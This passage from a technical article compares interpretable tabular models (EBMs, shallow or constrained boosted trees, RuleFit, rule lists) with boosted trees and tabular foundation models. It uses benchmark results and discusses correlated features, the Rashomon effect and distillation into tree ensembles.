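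Correlated features are a more serious problem. In the hospital that measures blood pressure in the morning and evening, a high pressure adds 10 points of risk. Training visits both columns in every cycle, so each curve may end up with a jump of about 5 points, and someone who looks only at the evening curve will see half the effect. Liyanage and Thayasivam state that training on one feature at a time mitigates the effects of collinearity, but they don't test this. It probably does keep the model from assigning the whole effect to one reading by chance. But we still can't tell which reading matters, and each curve still describes a change in one reading while the other stays fixed, which rarely happens in a real patient.

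As in any functional decomposition, part of an effect can also be moved between a heatmap and a curve without changing any prediction. Yang and colleagues remove this ambiguity by repeatedly subtracting the average of each row and column of the heatmap and adding it to the corresponding curve. The averages depend on how common each combination of feature values is, so correlations in the data can again change the heatmaps and curves.

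The Rashomon problem also affects EBMs. Even though they are fully readable, two that perform about equally well can differ in how much weight they give a feature. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM to predict income from census data, and sex was its fourth most important feature, with a score of 0.44. They then tuned the settings to reduce the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income. Sex fell to tenth place, with a score of 0.14, while the AUC stayed at about 0.93. The lower score doesn't prove that the second model treats men and women more equally, because other features could carry the same information.

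### Shallow and constrained trees

Ordinary boosting software can produce models of the same form. If every tree has a single split, the ensemble is a sum of one-feature functions. With a depth of two, each leaf depends on at most two features, so the ensemble can be plotted as curves and heatmaps, like an EBM. Yang and colleagues convert such an ensemble to this form, without changing its predictions, by grouping its leaves by the features on their paths and summing each group.

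An EBM fits its curves first and the pairs afterwards, while ordinary boosting with depth-two trees takes whichever split helps most. Yang and colleagues report that depth-two ensembles can predict better than EBMs for this reason. But nothing limits the number of pairs. With 79 features, a depth-two ensemble could contain 3,160 curves and heatmaps, so they recommend deleting the trivial ones after training. Shallow trees are also individually weaker, so a shallow model needs more of them. A hundred trees of depth two have at most 400 leaves, compared with 3,200 at depth five.

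Yang and colleagues stop at depth three. A series of heatmaps, one for each value of the third feature, can still show a function of three features. With four features, the tables become so large that separating the effects is difficult and sometimes impossible. The mortality model has depth four, which exceeds this limit.

Constraints can make deeper ensembles easier to understand, though not fully readable. A monotonic constraint forces the output to move in only one direction as a feature increases. During training, the algorithm rejects any split that would break this rule. A lender might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, since noisy data can otherwise produce dips that no one can justify. Attributions can't reliably show whether more income would help or hurt, but this constraint guarantees that it won't hurt if the other features stay the same. It doesn't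 determine how much the score would rise. A constraint can also be wrong, as when forcing predicted risk to rise with BMI hides the danger of being underweight.

Interaction constraints, which XGBoost and LightGBM both offer, specify groups of features that may appear together on a path through a tree. If each feature has its own group, the model is a sum of single-feature curves, even when the trees are deep. A hospital could let age interact with blood pressure but prevent the patient's postcode from interacting with any other feature. Within a large group, however, trees may still combine as many features as their depth allows, so a loose constraint leaves most of the difficulty of interpreting the model.

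### One tree or a short list of rules

A short decision tree or list of if-then rules is easier to follow than dozens of curves. A "born-again" tree that exactly reproduces an ensemble may be very large, so in practice people approximate the ensemble by training a small tree on its predictions or extracting a limited number of rules from its branches.

If the ensemble still makes the decisions, a small tree that approximates it is only another explanation, and it is wrong wherever the two disagree. When the small tree replaces the ensemble, its paths are the real reasons for the decisions, and disagreements with the ensemble can lower or raise accuracy. Even then, a slightly different training sample can produce a very different tree.

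RuleFit, a method from 2008, takes the second route. It grows an ensemble, turns the branches into rules, and fits a lasso regression that keeps only the useful ones, together with some of the original features. In Krishnamoorthy's study, the average RuleFit model for a real dataset had 133 terms. That is about a twentieth as many as LightGBM's 3,051 leaves, but it is still a long list, and Krishnamoorthy estimates that a typical rule has three or four conditions. A patient may also satisfy many rules at once, some of which raise the prediction while others lower it.

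True rule lists avoid the overlap by applying only the first rule that fits. The CORELS algorithm can prove that its list is the best possible for its objective, but it requires every feature to be turned into yes-or-no questions first, and choosing the cut-offs can lose information.

### EBMs against boosted trees

In July 2026, Krishnamoorthy compared these methods on 40 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Each score is an average over five test sets, and he chose the settings by cross-validation within each training set. Sixteen of the datasets are synthetic, and he built them to contain particular interactions. His method, IAIML, combines patterns of one or two conditions in a sparse regression. The table shows the better of its two versions.

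| Model | AUC, all 40 | AUC, 24 real | AUC, 16 synthetic | Average size on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9188 | 0.9080 | 0.9350 | 2,278 table cells |
| LightGBM | 0.9174 | 0.9094 | 0.9295 | 3,051 leaves |
| XGBoost | 0.9168 | 0.9079 | 0.9301 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9118 | 0.9003 | 0.9289 | 133 terms |
| IAIML | 0.9105 | 0.9002 | 0.9259 | 140 terms |

The EBM ranks first only because of the synthetic datasets, many of which contain the pairwise interactions that EBMs are built to detect. On real data, LightGBM leads by only 0.0014. The differences between datasets are far larger, and Krishnamoorthy didn't test whether EBM and LightGBM differ significantly. Even the compact models lose only about 0.009. On three small medical datasets with 155 to 768 patients, IAIML beat all the others, probably because a small model is less able to fit noise.

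An older comparison from the EBM software's documentation, which Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce, had similar results. EBM and XGBoost scored almost the same on census income (0.928 and 0.927) and credit card fraud (0.981 each). On a small heart disease dataset, EBM scored 0.898, logistic regression 0.895, and XGBoost 0.851.

The results for EBMs are less favourable on TabArena, a benchmark that researchers keep updating. It ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In *TabArena* (2025), tuned and ensembled EBMs had a rating of 1,292, compared with 1,532 for LightGBM, 1,489 for CatBoost and 1,446 for XGBoost. At those ratings, LightGBM would beat an EBM in about 80% of comparisons.

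Elo counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, so a model that is slightly worse everywhere can rank far below its rival. TabArena's other score, improvability, is the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's, averaged over datasets. The EBM's improvability was 14.4% and LightGBM's was 8.3%. If these averages applied to a single dataset, the EBM's error would be about 7% higher than LightGBM's. On Krishnamoorthy's real datasets, the corresponding figure is 1.5%, taking 1 minus the AUC as the error. TabArena also includes numerical outcomes and outcomes with several classes, which may explain part of the difference.

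The averages don't show on which real tasks EBMs lose the most accuracy, but we can work out what such a task would look like. One example is the tree that gives 80 points only when fever, cough and headache occur together. The best model made of curves and heatmaps is off by 10 points for every patient and explains 86% of the variance. The best model made of curves alone explains 43%. A tree of depth three can represent this function exactly.

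But flexibility helps only if training can find the pattern. One of Krishnamoorthy's synthetic outcomes depends on whether certain groups of three features contain an odd or even number of ones, so no single feature or pair helps predict it. XGBoost and LightGBM did no better than the EBM, and every model scored between 0.50 and 0.52, close to guessing.

Among transparent models, it is the linear ones that often give up a lot of accuracy. *Beyond IID* (2026) reports that, across 142 datasets, tuned linear models had an average normalised error of 0.57, compared with 0.17 for CatBoost and 0.18 for LightGBM.

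A hospital can measure how much accuracy it would lose with an EBM by training both models on its own patients' data and comparing them on the same held-out rows. It can't work this out from these averages. In Liyanage and Thayasivam's experiments, an EBM with default settings took between 22 seconds and 8 minutes to train, so the comparison takes little time.

### Boosted trees are no longer the upper end

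For years, boosted trees set the standard of accuracy that a transparent model had to meet. Tabular foundation models have now overtaken them on common benchmarks. These are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table, such a model takes the labelled rows as input and predicts the missing outcomes without adjusting its weights.

In September 2026, Prior Labs reported in *TabPFN-3.5* that the top ten entries on TabArena were all foundation models or AutoML systems, which automatically tune and combine many models. Its own TabPFN-3.5 had a rating of 1,866, and LightGBM, the best of the boosted trees, had 1,404, which implies a win rate of about 93% for TabPFN-3.5 against LightGBM. The average improvability was 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5 and 16.4% for LightGBM.

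Prior Labs has an interest in this result, but its competitors find the same order. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks its own foundation model only eleventh of 99 entries. In November, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) took first place among single models with a rating of 1,962, and every version of the model scored more than 300 points above the best tuned trees and conventional neural networks.

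Elo ratings depend on which models take part, so these ratings can't simply be added to the EBM's 2025 deficit. LightGBM's rating, for example, was 1,532 in the earlier table and 1,404 in the later one. Still, anyone who wants the highest accuracy on a typical tabular dataset now has to compare an EBM with a foundation model, and the gap between those two is probably wider than the one between EBMs and boosted trees.

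#### Where trees hold up

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, found a more even split across 1,815 datasets. The best model was a boosted tree ensemble on 31.6% of them, a conventional neural network on 33.9% and the foundation model TabPFN on 34.5%. But they used TabPFN v2, which is several versions older than TabPFN-3.5, and ran all the models at default settings. Trees and networks also had more chances to win, with three entries each to TabPFN's one.

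Jiang and colleagues found that trees tended to win when features were skewed, with a few very large values. They suggest this is because trees use only the order of the values, but that is doubtful, since they had already transformed the numerical features for every model in a way that removes most skew. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, looked for such patterns in TabArena's 51 datasets. None of the hundreds of dataset properties they examined reliably separated the datasets where trees beat neural networks. One was associated with the advantage of foundation models, but it didn't help predict the winner on a new dataset. With only 51 datasets, they may have missed real patterns.

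Standard benchmarks mostly use random splits, in which the test rows resemble the training rows. *Beyond IID* adds harder cases, such as predicting for a hospital absent from the training data or for a later period. The foundation models in that study did best on small tables with random splits and fell behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on new groups. Tuned neural networks ranked first on most of the difficult subsets. CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, led only on tables that had a categorical feature with more than 50 categories.

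TabPFN-3.5 came out after that study. Prior Labs reports that it ranks first on the benchmark overall, but that tuned neural networks are still ahead on large tables and on predictions for new groups or later periods. Several people who worked on *Beyond IID* also work at Prior Labs, so their finding that foundation models lose on some data runs against their interest.

Boosted trees clearly keep their speed advantage on ordinary hardware. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CatBoost prediction took 1.2 milliseconds on one processor core. The fastest foundation model tested took 151 milliseconds on a graphics processor, too slow for a fraud check that has to finish in two milliseconds. Trees can also perform better on individual datasets. On one with 1,558 features describing internet advertisements, CatBoost had an AUC of 0.978 and the foundation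 model TabICLv2 had 0.972.

### Turning a foundation model into trees

Tanna and colleagues try to combine the two by distillation, in which a large "teacher" model supplies the training targets for a smaller "student". For a fraudulent payment, the student's target might be the teacher's estimate of a 70% chance of fraud, rather than just the label "fraud". If the teacher had access to a row's true label, it would just repeat that label with near certainty. Tanna and colleagues therefore divide the training rows into five parts and have the teacher label each part using only the other four.

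They tested this on 153 classification datasets. TabICLv2 had an average AUC of 0.908, and an XGBoost student trained on its predictions had 0.882. XGBoost without a teacher had 0.872 and CatBoost 0.876. Distillation closed a little over a quarter of the gap between XGBoost and TabICLv2, and the student took 1.9 milliseconds per prediction. The student beat CatBoost on only 51% of the datasets, though its wins were about twice as large as its losses. The paper's abstract describes CatBoost as tuned, but all the tree models had the same fixed settings, so a well-tuned ensemble might have matched the student. Distillation can also make performance worse. On the advertisement data, where the teacher was already behind CatBoost, the student's AUC dropped to 0.950.

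The student was built for speed, and the gain in transparency is limited. A foundation model has no tree splits, so TreeSHAP can't be used on it, and computing its attributions generally means running it on many altered rows. The student is an ordinary tree ensemble, so TreeSHAP can compute its attributions exactly. But it has 300 trees of depth six, with up to 64 leaves each, and is as hard to read as any ensemble that size. A bank can also correctly report the student's attributions only if the student, not the teacher, scores the applicants.

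The same targets could in principle train an EBM or a depth-two ensemble, which people could then read directly. Tanna and colleagues didn't try this, so we don't know how much of the teacher's advantage would remain. Readers would also need to remember that a bump in the resulting curve for income might reflect either the applicants in the bank's data or a pattern the teacher learned from artificial tables.
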